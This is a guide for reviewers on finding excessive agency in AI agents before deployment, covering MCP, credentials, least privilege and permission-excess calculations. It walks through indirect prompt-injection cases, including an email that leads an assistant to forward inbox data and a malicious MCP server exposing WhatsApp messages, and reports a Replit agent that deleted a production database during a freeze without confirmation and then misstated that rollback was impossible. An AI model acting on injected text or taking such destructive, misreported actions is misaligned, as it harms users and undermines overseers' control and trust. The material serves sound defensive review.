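# Excessive agency in AI agents: finding overly broad data access and untrusted inputs before deployment

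## How agents get access to data and why their inputs matter

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses a tool, receives the result and acts again. A tool is a function the agent can call, for example to read a file, query a database or send an email. Organisations give agents access to mailboxes, customer records and source code because agents can do little useful work without it.

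An agent has excessive agency when it has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. The excess may do no harm for months, until the model makes a mistake or an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads. The agent can then do whatever its permissions allow. A reviewer can look for the excess before release by checking the agent's credentials, code and behaviour in tests, starting with how the agent gets its access and how outside text reaches the model.

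### The agent loop

A language model only produces output, usually text. The software around it sends it the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call one of the tools. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the call, adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from, and runs the model again.

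Consider an invented customer-support agent at an online shop. Its task is to answer order questions from the person who opened the ticket, and it has four tools:

- `read_ticket` returns the text of a support ticket;
- `query_database` runs a query on the shop's database;
- `send_email` sends an email;
- `fetch_url` retrieves the contents of a web address.

Suppose a customer opens a ticket to ask when a parcel will arrive. The model first requests `read_ticket`, and the software puts the customer's message into the context. The model then writes a database query for the order, and the software runs it and adds the resulting rows to the context. In the third turn, the model drafts a reply and requests `send_email`. The model chooses each step based on what is in the context at that point, not from a sequence a programmer wrote in advance.

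Real agents follow the same pattern with some limits added. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a task and six tools. At every turn, the model could either call one tool or reply in text. A run ended when the model replied in text, called a tool that did not exist, or finished its fifth turn. In the main experiment, the first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, so the model had to decide whether to try again or do something else. Error messages are therefore also part of the input, and they can change what an agent does next.

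### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Each application and each service needs to implement the protocol only once, as Hugging Face's *MCP Course* explains, whereas developers without a standard may need a separate connector for every pairing of application and service. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the de facto standard for communication among AI services.

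The protocol has three parts. The host is the application that the person uses, and it coordinates the model. Inside the host run one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers. A server offers tools, such as a search of a company's files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current specification that deals with tools, sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers, and the server returns a list.
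2. The model selects a tool.
3. The client sends the call, with the tool's name and arguments, to the server.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It adds that a human should always be able to refuse a call. In technical standards, "should" is a strong recommendation, not a requirement, so an application can follow the protocol and still run every call without asking anyone. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an application using MCP has a person approve tool calls.

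One host can connect to many servers at once, so text from one server can influence calls to another. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions were enough to make the client expose the user's WhatsApp messages. The attack did not require a flaw in the trusted server.

### Credentials, roles and scopes

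A request from the model has no effect unless a service accepts it. The service first checks a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity. The software around the model normally holds the credential and attaches it to the request. The service can check what that identity is permitted to do, but not which ticket, email or web page led the model to make the request.

An agent's permission scope is the set of operations and data that its credentials allow, including those the agent never uses. Developers set this scope in several places, often at different times.

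Databases grant permissions to an identity or role. In SQL, the usual language for querying databases, `SELECT` reads rows, while `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` add, change and remove them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, describes in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* a tool that only needs to read data but connects with an identity that has all four permissions. The database will accept a deletion from that tool even if the tool's description mentions only reading.

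A service account is an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. It is easy to set up because one account can serve every user, but it can also remove the boundaries between users. In another of OWASP's examples, a tool for reading the current user's documents connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's files. Only the tool's code or the model's choice of arguments then prevents one user from seeing another's documents. OWASP recommends that the tool act under the specific user's identity, with the minimum privileges necessary.

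Agents commonly get access to data through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. An agent that summarises a mailbox can work with a read-only scope. Adding a scope for sending would also let it send mail, which summarising doesn't require. Many of these tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that an attacker with a stolen token can make requests that look legitimate to the service. They also require servers to check that a token is meant for them, and forbid them to pass on a token that belongs to another service.

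MCP servers need a closer look because authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Where developers include it, remote servers that communicate over HTTP should use a flow based on OAuth. Servers that run on the user's own machine should take credentials from their environment, usually from settings stored on that machine. A local server can then do whatever those credentials permit, even if nobody chose them with an agent in mind. The specification allows but does not require a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so a shorter tool list sometimes reflects a narrower grant.

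Implementations often lack access controls that the protocol makes possible. According to the NSA, many have no authentication, and those that do often don't distinguish between reading, creating, updating and deleting. The agency cites the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Users gave the server blanket permission to act for them, and its tools could get read and write access to both private and public repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could therefore read private content and publish it in a public repository.

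An agent's permissions can also grow while it works. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that long tasks may need additional privileges as new information comes in. The July 2026 version of MCP clarifies "step-up authorisation", in which a client asks for further scopes partway through a task, and advises clients to keep the scopes they requested earlier. This avoids interrupting the task, but it also means the agent may finish with broader permissions than it had at the start.

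### Least privilege

These examples break the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight principles for designing protection into computers in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question about misuse arises. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. Earlier in the paper, they use an airline to show how authority can be divided. A reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline might withhold that list from the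 reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

Developers of conventional software can often work out from the code which operations a program will perform, and grant permission for those. This is harder with an agent because the model chooses its operations during the run. Parkinson and colleagues point out that when several tools would complete a task, choosing among them is an access-control decision. One tool might edit a single record and another the entire database. An agent with permission to use both breaks no access rule by picking the second, but it uses far more authority than the task requires. Least privilege for agents therefore applies to both the permissions the developer grants and the model's choices within them.

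Organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its examples include a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

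### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

The system prompt, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results all reach the model in one context, and any of them can affect what it produces next. An agent built on a current model may therefore act on instructions that did not come from its developer or user, which makes broad permissions a greater concern for reviewers.

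Other software has had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as the name field on a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can label some of that text as data, but the label is part of the same text and doesn't enforce the separation.

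*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for measuring this weakness. The test uses a task, a piece of data and an unrelated request, called a probe. In one example, the task is to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. The researchers run the model once with the probe among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the probe inside the data, where the model should only analyse it as part of the text. A program can score the outputs by looking for "murder", the answer to the probe, because the word is very unlikely to appear unless the model has followed the request.

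The separation score considers only the cases in which the telltale word appears when the probe is among the instructions. It is the percentage of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data, so a perfect separator would score 100%. Suppose the word appears in 90 outputs when the probe is an instruction, and in 36 of those same cases when the probe is data. The word is absent in the other 54, so the score is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

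Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 such cases, and none of the models they tested achieved high separation. Their prompt for GPT-4 repeatedly told the model to take instructions only from the task block. Better prompts and further training either failed to improve separation much or made the models less useful. The models are now old, and the test covers single exchanges, not agents with tools, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail. The test does show that the problem can occur without an attacker. In the paper's illustration, a simulated email client is told to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. A friendly message about a team event asks its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model sends the confirmation.

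Attackers can exploit the same weakness deliberately through prompt injection, which is any text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a CV. The attacker then needs no account on the system and no contact with the user, only a way to write something the agent will later process. So any content that someone outside the trusted group can write or alter is an untrusted input, even if it looks ordinary.

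Developers can lower the risk of prompt injection by training models to prioritize genuine instructions, marking outside content more clearly, or trying to detect attacks. David C considers these measures worthwhile but doubts that they will ever stop prompt injection completely. Filters for known attack phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that represents instructions and data differently inside the model from the start. If this approach works at scale, the weakness is in current designs rather than in language models generally. For now, reviewers still have to assume that some injected instructions will succeed.

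### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does damage by using the agent's authority. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and staff had given it a licence to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and the company lost them.

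The user had no permission to access that file, but the compiler did. Hardy noted that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. A simple check on file names would not have helped, because users sometimes had good reasons to send output to other directories. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user and its licence, with no way to specify which applied to a particular file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

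Agents can easily end up in the same position as the compiler. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion. The system needed to check whether the insider had the right to delete logs. Checking the agent's credential would not have caught the problem, since the credential was valid.

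In Hardy's case, the compiler received the file name through a single, known field that engineers could redesign, but an agent can pick up a request from anywhere in its context. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused, using ordinary software controls that do not depend on the model's judgement. The worst case to plan for is the harm an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

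David C also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to query a company's customer database, since few companies would let the stranger do so.

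## What counts as excessive agency

Excessive agency is on OWASP's list of the ten most serious security risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). OWASP defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The vulnerability therefore lies in what developers connect to the model.

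The damage can start when a weak model invents a fact, when a harmless but badly written prompt confuses a good model, or when a malicious user, a compromised tool or another agent injects instructions. If the online shop's support agent deletes a customer's order history, it may have misread "please clear my last order", or someone may have planted the request in a ticket. Either way, the history is lost, and the agent never needed the ability to delete orders. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take steps that a person would probably not approve, for instance because its permissions were too broad. An agent can therefore do well in prompt-injection tests and still have excessive agency.

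### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

OWASP gives three root causes, and an agent may have any combination of them.

Excessive functionality means the agent's tools can do things its task does not require. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer wants an agent to read documents and chooses a third-party extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, a developer tries out a plugin, switches to a better one and leaves the old one available to the agent. Open-ended tools allow the most damage. An agent that only has to write a file could use a tool that runs any command on the machine, but OWASP recommends one that can only write files.

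An agent has excessive permissions when other systems allow it to do more than its task requires. For example, an agent that recommends products may need to read only the products table in a shop's database. Access to any other table would then be excessive, even if none of the agent's tools uses it.

Excessive autonomy means that a high-impact action goes ahead without an independent check. OWASP's example is a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm. The agent has too much autonomy even if deleting documents is part of its task and its permissions are appropriate.

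It helps to assess functionality and permissions separately, because checking only one can miss excess in the other. A tool may have a delete function but connect through a read-only credential, in which case the service will refuse the deletion. Conversely, a read-only tool may connect through a database identity that can also delete records. The tool list doesn't show this excess permission, which becomes usable as soon as someone updates the tool or finds a way to pass it a different command.

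The shop's support agent could have excessive agency for all three reasons. It has no obvious use for `fetch_url` when answering order questions, so that tool is excess functionality. Its `query_database` tool accepts any query, and the permissions of its database role determine how much damage a bad query can do. If `send_email` can send to any address without review, the agent also has more autonomy than it needs to answer the person who opened the ticket.

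### The mailbox case

OWASP gives an example that involves all three causes. A personal assistant summarises a user's incoming email. It needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the model. The assistant follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

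OWASP proposes three changes, each of which removes a different cause:

| Change | Cause it removes | What happens if the model obeys the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Use an extension that can only read mail | Excessive functionality | The model has no tool for sending the message |
| Connect through OAuth with a read-only scope | Excessive permissions | The model calls the sending function, but the mail service refuses |
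| Make the user review each draft and press "send" | Excessive autonomy | The message waits for a person, who may or may not spot the problem |

These changes remove the attacker's route for getting data out, provided the agent has no other tool that could send it. They don't stop the injection, so the attacker's email still reaches the model, which may still write a misleading summary.

Either of the first two changes would block this theft, but each covers a case the other doesn't. If a developer later adds a second mail tool that uses the same login, a read-only scope will still prevent that tool from sending mail. The narrow extension helps when a mail service doesn't offer a scope as limited as the task. User review is the least dependable of the three because it relies on someone's attention, but it may be the best option for an assistant whose job includes sending mail.

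OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the agent can send mail, but classes this as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it. A rate limit wouldn't stop an attacker who needs only one message to steal a password. Even with the three changes, the agent still has more access than it needs, because a read-only scope normally covers the whole mailbox, including years of old messages, and the task concerns only new ones.

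### The difference from improper output handling

OWASP has a separate entry for improper output handling, in which an application passes a model's output to another component without checking it properly. Suppose the support agent's reply contains program code, and the shop's website runs that code in the customer's browser. This can happen even if the agent has no excess access, because the website failed to display the code as plain text.

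Excessive agency can cause damage even when the agent's output is valid. For example, a request to delete order 4417 may have the right format, refer to a real order and pass every validation check, even though the agent should not have been able to delete that order.

Some tools are harder to classify. OWASP says a plugin has excessive functionality if it is meant to run one particular shell command but fails to block others. Better checks on the model's output would also fix that plugin. Replacing it with a tool that can run only the one command is usually safer, because a filter has to catch every way of writing a forbidden command.

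### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency has appeared in all three editions of OWASP's list. It ranked eighth in the 2023 edition, and its entry, *LLM08*, already gave the three root causes and listed both attacks and ordinary errors as triggers. The 2025 edition moved it up to sixth, as LLM06, and added manipulated outputs to the definition and compromised peer agents to the triggers. It ranks third, as LLM03, in the third edition, published in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). The causes remain the same, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

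In an interview with the software-security company ReversingLabs, Jeremy London of Keeper Security attributes excessive agency's rise on the new list to a change in what organisations deploy. Most early applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools, but by 2026 agents with memory, tools and access to files had become the norm. Unbounded consumption, the risk of runaway computing use and cost, rose further, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls excessive agency's climb the biggest on the list.

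Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for the project's text classifiers to sort into categories. The community vote counts for 75% of the final ranking and the incident data for 25%. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders kept the vote dominant because they did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

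With such weights, the incident data can reverse the order of two risks. Suppose one risk scores 80 out of 100 among voters and 20 in the incident data. Its weighted average is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65. Another risk scores 70 among voters and 60 in the incident data, for an average of 67.5. The second risk ranks higher even though voters considered it less serious. If the voters' scores had been far enough apart, the incident data could not have reversed the order.

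The weights given to the vote and to incidents matter a great deal for prompt injection, which came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. They matter less for excessive agency, since the two measures largely agree on it. OWASP's September press announcement of the list (2026) quoted Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who said that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti reports this too, but elsewhere describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which the two fully agree.

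OWASP says the count for prompt injection is low because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried it, or if victims had failed to notice or report the attacks. Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking low in the vote but high in the incident data. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs also interviewed, says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect harm that has already happened.

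Neither measure gives the probability that an agent will cause harm, which would require knowing how many agents were in use, for how long, and how many incidents occurred. The counts also depend on how the classifiers treat overlapping risks. The mailbox case could reasonably go under prompt injection, excessive agency or disclosure of sensitive information, because it involves all three. Rankings are also relative. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more kinds of failure. Excessive agency's third place is a good reason to check for it early in a review, but does not show whether a particular agent has it.

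### Least agency

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. The 2026 edition of the older list covers models that serve as components of an application, and refers readers to the agentic list for models that act in their own right.

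The agentic list introduces a principle of "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) relates that minimum to the business problem the agent is meant to solve. For the online shop, a reviewer could ask whether the agent needs to send replies itself or could draft them for staff. If most customers only want to know where their parcel is, an ordinary program that looks up the tracking number may be enough, without an agent.

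Someone applying least privilege would not necessarily ask those questions, because the principle deals with permissions. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives two reasons why checking permissions one by one can miss the risk from an agent. The first is gatekeeping, where an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve access for others. For example, an agent that handles IT requests might be unable to open the payroll system but able to give someone else access to it. The second is composition, meaning that an agent's reach also depends on what it can get other agents to do. If the support agent can hand tasks to a billing agent that issues refunds, an instruction planted in a ticket may lead to a refund, even though the support agent has no permission to issue one.

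The list pairs least agency with strong observability, the ability to see what agents are doing, why, and with which tools and identities. HUMAN Security, which sells products for monitoring and controlling agents, argues that each principle is inadequate without the other. Observability is less useful in a review before release, because there is little activity to observe yet. OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency treats logging and monitoring as ways to limit damage, not prevent it.

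### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 shows how excessive agency can cause damage without an attacker. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was trying it out. On the ninth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he found that the agent had deleted a live company database. It did this during a freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that screenshots showed the agent had not asked for confirmation.

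The agent then told Lemkin that the database could not be rolled back. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). But the entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to permanent data loss. Such discrepancies are a reason to be cautious about rankings based on incident databases.

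Excessive permissions are the clearest cause. Software teams normally keep a development database for building and testing, and a production database for live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never have been possible. The agent needed permission to change the development database, but not to delete live data, especially during a freeze.

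Excessive autonomy also contributed. The freeze was an instruction to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. A confirmation step in the database software would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse. There is less evidence of excessive functionality, because an agent that builds applications with databases may need to delete tables during development.

Replit first addressed the agent's permissions. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode that would let users work with the agent without risking live code. According to Replit's current documentation, each published app gets a production database separate from its development database. This separation makes the agent's reason for attempting a deletion much less important.

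Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the incident under "rogue agents", a category that covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. That label fits some of what Lemkin reported, including fabricated data, but it depends on why the model acted as it did, and there is little evidence about that. The agent's apology for a "catastrophic error in judgement" is more text from the same model, and Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its claim about rollback or lacked information about the options. Access is much easier to establish, because a reviewer could have tried the development agent's credential on a production database before release and seen whether it worked.

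### When the task is open-ended

In the Replit case, the freeze and the separate purpose of a development database make it easy to say what was excessive, but it is often harder. Every part of OWASP's definition is relative to what the task needs, so if nobody has specified the task, two reviewers can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that these agents take on very different tasks across several systems, so the authority they need changes from one task to the next. A personal assistant may have to read a calendar in the morning and pay an invoice in the afternoon. It couldn't pay the invoice if it were restricted to the calendar, but permanent access to both would be excessive most of the time.

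Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency — pointed at the right thing." He argues that a system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security faults. He also says that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on each run.

These arguments show that no set of permissions is excessive in itself, but the concept is still meaningful. One way to apply it is to set the limit separately for each task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving an agent the minimum capabilities for its current task and adjusting them as the task changes. Any increase should need explicit authorisation. The personal assistant could then start the day with access to the calendar and receive permission to pay one invoice when the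 user requests that payment.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that grants should be "task-shaped, not tool-shaped". A tool-shaped grant might let the support agent use the database, while a task-shaped one would let it look up the orders of the customer who opened the ticket. The paper also advises developers to compare ways of doing a task before they trim the permissions for any one of them. The support agent could answer the customer by writing its own database queries or by calling a function that returns the status of one order, but the function requires far less authority.

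Developers can identify some excess agency from a partial description of the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments the agent may pass, how much data comes back, and how much authority it may hand to other agents. A developer who can't list every command a coding agent will need can still rule out access to the production database. They can also rule out email to outside addresses if no planned use requires it.

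This also answers much of Maccherone's case. A system that repairs its own code needs permission to change that code, but not to read customer records. Limiting what a credential can access does not require predicting the agent's behaviour. The unpredictability Maccherone describes makes such limits more useful, since they apply whatever the agent does.

It is harder to settle who decides the scope of each task while the agent is running. *Authorization Architectures* describes PAuth, a system that infers the permissions a task needs from its description in ordinary language. Such descriptions can be ambiguous, and an attacker who manipulates the prompt may get the system to grant more permissions than the user intended. Narrow limits also have drawbacks, including refusals of legitimate actions, delays and extra approval requests, and researchers have not agreed on how to weigh these against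 the attacks prevented.

Developers of general-purpose agents need to set a limit on the agent's data access and actions that no request can widen, and a reviewer can ask for it in writing. If the developer cannot say which tasks the agent is for, or which data and actions are off limits, the reviewer has no basis for accepting the agent's permissions and should record that as a finding.

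## Comparing granted permissions with needed ones

Once the developer has put the agent's tasks and limits in writing, a reviewer can compare its permissions with what those tasks need. The review has six steps:

1. List the tools and every function each one exposes.
2. Find the identity that each function uses.
3. Expand roles and inherited access into effective permissions, meaning everything the identity can actually do.
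4. List the data within reach.
5. Write down what the task needs.
6. Take the difference.

The last step is simple arithmetic. Most mistakes happen earlier, when a reviewer trusts a tool's description or a role's name.

### Building the inventory

The inventory should list individual functions, because a single connector labelled "mail" may be able to search, send, delete and change forwarding rules. It should also include plugins left over from development. Code scanners can generate much of this inventory automatically, and the reviewer can check it against the tool list the model receives at runtime.

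A tool's code may have access that its description doesn't mention. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 MCP applications and found functions that use the network in 1,438 and functions that use system resources in 1,237. Many tools need such functions, so these counts don't measure excess access. But a plugin can inherit broad privileges from the machine it runs on, with little isolation, so the inventory for a local server needs to include the operating-system account that runs it and the files that account can open.

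For each function, the reviewer then records which credential the software attaches and which other programs share that credential. A credential usually carries a role, and the role's name may stand for a long list of permissions. Roles can inherit permissions from other roles, and a wildcard can cover every operation a service offers.

*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compares granted and required permissions in 789 serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. After expanding the wildcards, which let a short policy grant many permissions, the researchers counted 538,390 granted permissions and 1,896 required ones. That is about 284 granted for each one needed, but the average is a poor guide to a typical application, since 52.3% had no excess at all. Applications with wildcards could do without 98.69% of their permissions, compared with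 61.78% for those without wildcards. These applications were not agents, but an agent's tools can run under the same kinds of cloud role.

Permission names can also mislead. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the operations that each permission allows in ten widely used applications. In Outlook, the operations allowed by `Mail.Read` are not a subset of those allowed by `Mail.ReadWrite`, although the names suggest they are. The provider's table of permissions and operations is a safer guide than the names.

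Even a complete list of formal grants may omit some of what the agent can reach. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes granted authority from reachable authority, which also includes access through cached sessions and credentials that another identity has delegated. An agent with no grant for the payroll system might still reach it through a session that an earlier job left open.

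For the online shop's support agent, the finished inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Identity | Effective permissions | Data within reach | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Help-desk service account | Read any ticket | All customers' tickets | The open ticket |
| `query_database` | Shared database account | Read, add, change and delete rows in 12 tables | All the shop's records | One customer's orders and deliveries |
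| `send_email` | Shop's support mailbox | Send to any address | None directly | A reply to the ticket's author |
| `fetch_url` | None | Open any public web address | Public web pages | Nothing |

The reviewer should add up access across all the tools, not judge each one alone. *MCP-38* (2026) points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all the tools loaded together.

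### Calculating the excess

Let G be the set of permissions the agent has, and N the set its task needs. The excess is the set of permissions in G that are not in N:

`E = G \ N`

The support agent's database account can run `SELECT`, `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE` on each of 12 tables. If one grant is one operation on one table, G contains 4 × 12 = 48 grants. To answer questions about orders, the agent needs only `SELECT` on the orders and deliveries tables, so N contains 2 grants. The excess is 48 − 2 = 46 grants, or about 96% of the total.

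Of those 46 permissions, 36 let the agent add, change or delete data, and 10 let it read tables the task doesn't involve, such as staff records or supplier contracts. Removing all 46 would prevent the agent from altering the database or reading those tables.

The reverse difference, `N \ G`, is also worth calculating because it contains anything the task needs that the agent lacks. If the agent must also check whether a product is back in stock, it needs to read a third table. Leaving that permission out of `N` makes the excess look larger by one and causes a failure after release. A developer under pressure to fix the failure may then restore the whole original role.

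The size of E is a poor measure of risk because every grant counts equally, whether it lets the agent delete orders or read a list of product categories. A developer could remove 40 harmless grants, leave six dangerous ones and report an 87% reduction. Reviewers should therefore report which grants are in E as well as how many.

### One customer's rows

Suppose the developer removes all 46 excess grants. By the count above, the excess is now zero, but the agent can still read every customer's orders and deliveries. If the shop has 30,000 customers, the agent can read 30,000 people's records to answer a question from one of them. An attacker could inject an instruction into a ticket to request any of those records.

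The calculation left this out because it counted whole tables. Counting each customer's rows separately gives 2 × 30,000 = 60,000 readable sets of records, of which the task needs two. The reviewer could go further and count each column separately, since a delivery question may need the delivery date but not the customer's phone number.

The same problem occurs with actions. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, points out that OAuth usually grants a type of operation, such as making transfers. The user's task may require only one transfer of $100 to Bob. If granted and needed permissions are compared by type of operation, the agent has no excess permission, yet it can transfer other amounts to other people.

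Many databases offer row-level security, which restricts the rows each query can access. For example, a rule can require the customer number on a row to match the customer number for the current session. If the agent then queries all orders, it receives only those of the customer who opened the ticket.

The software around the model should take the customer number from the ticket record and set it before the query runs. If the model supplies the number as an argument, an injected instruction can change it, and the database will still apply the rule, but to the wrong customer. A reviewer can test this by opening a ticket as one customer and asking for another customer's order.

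### Reading and writing

Read access puts confidentiality at risk, while write access also lets an agent destroy or falsify records. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *MAP* with a server that was meant only to produce reports but whose database credential had administrative privileges. Adversarial text in the context led the workflow to choose an administrative operation that deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The audit log recorded the deletion as a normal command from an authorised account.

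A read-only credential would have prevented that deletion, but the agent could still have disclosed the names and email addresses. Disclosure can be harder to reverse than deletion because a company can restore a deleted table from a backup but cannot recall leaked data. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent can read before approving even a read-only permission.

Some choices between sufficient permissions trade broader access against a greater ability to make changes. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient permission covers 286 operations in 10 services, including BigQuery's write operations. Another is Google's read-only credential for its cloud platform, which covers 565 operations in 27 services. The first covers fewer operations and services but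 can change more, so neither is simply the smaller permission.

### Shared accounts and acting as the user

Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software, offers three arrangements that illustrate the main options for an agent's identity. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, describe them in a study of third-party apps:

- Delegated permissions let an app act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user may access.
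- Application permissions let it act without a user, often across the whole organisation.
- Resource-specific consent limits it to a particular resource, such as one team or chat.

Permissions with similar names can grant very different access. `User.Read` lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read every profile in the organisation.

Having the support agent act as the user would remove much of its unneeded access to rows, because a customer can normally see only their own orders. To do this, the software has to pass the user's identity all the way to the service that holds the data. Guidance on agents from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists failure to do this as a common mistake.

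Acting as the user does not guarantee narrow access, however. If an administrator asks an agent to summarise a meeting and the agent has all the administrator's rights, it could also change other people's accounts. The agent should have only the permissions that the user has and the task needs. Agents that run with no user present need their own identity. For an agent that checks stock overnight, the developer can limit that identity to the stock records.

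Permissions are harder to trim when programs share an identity. Ma and colleagues explain that if a reporting tool and a maintenance tool use the same database account, the database gives both tools the account's full permissions. Removing a permission that the reporting tool doesn't need could break the maintenance tool. The reviewer should recommend separate accounts before trying to trim either tool's access.

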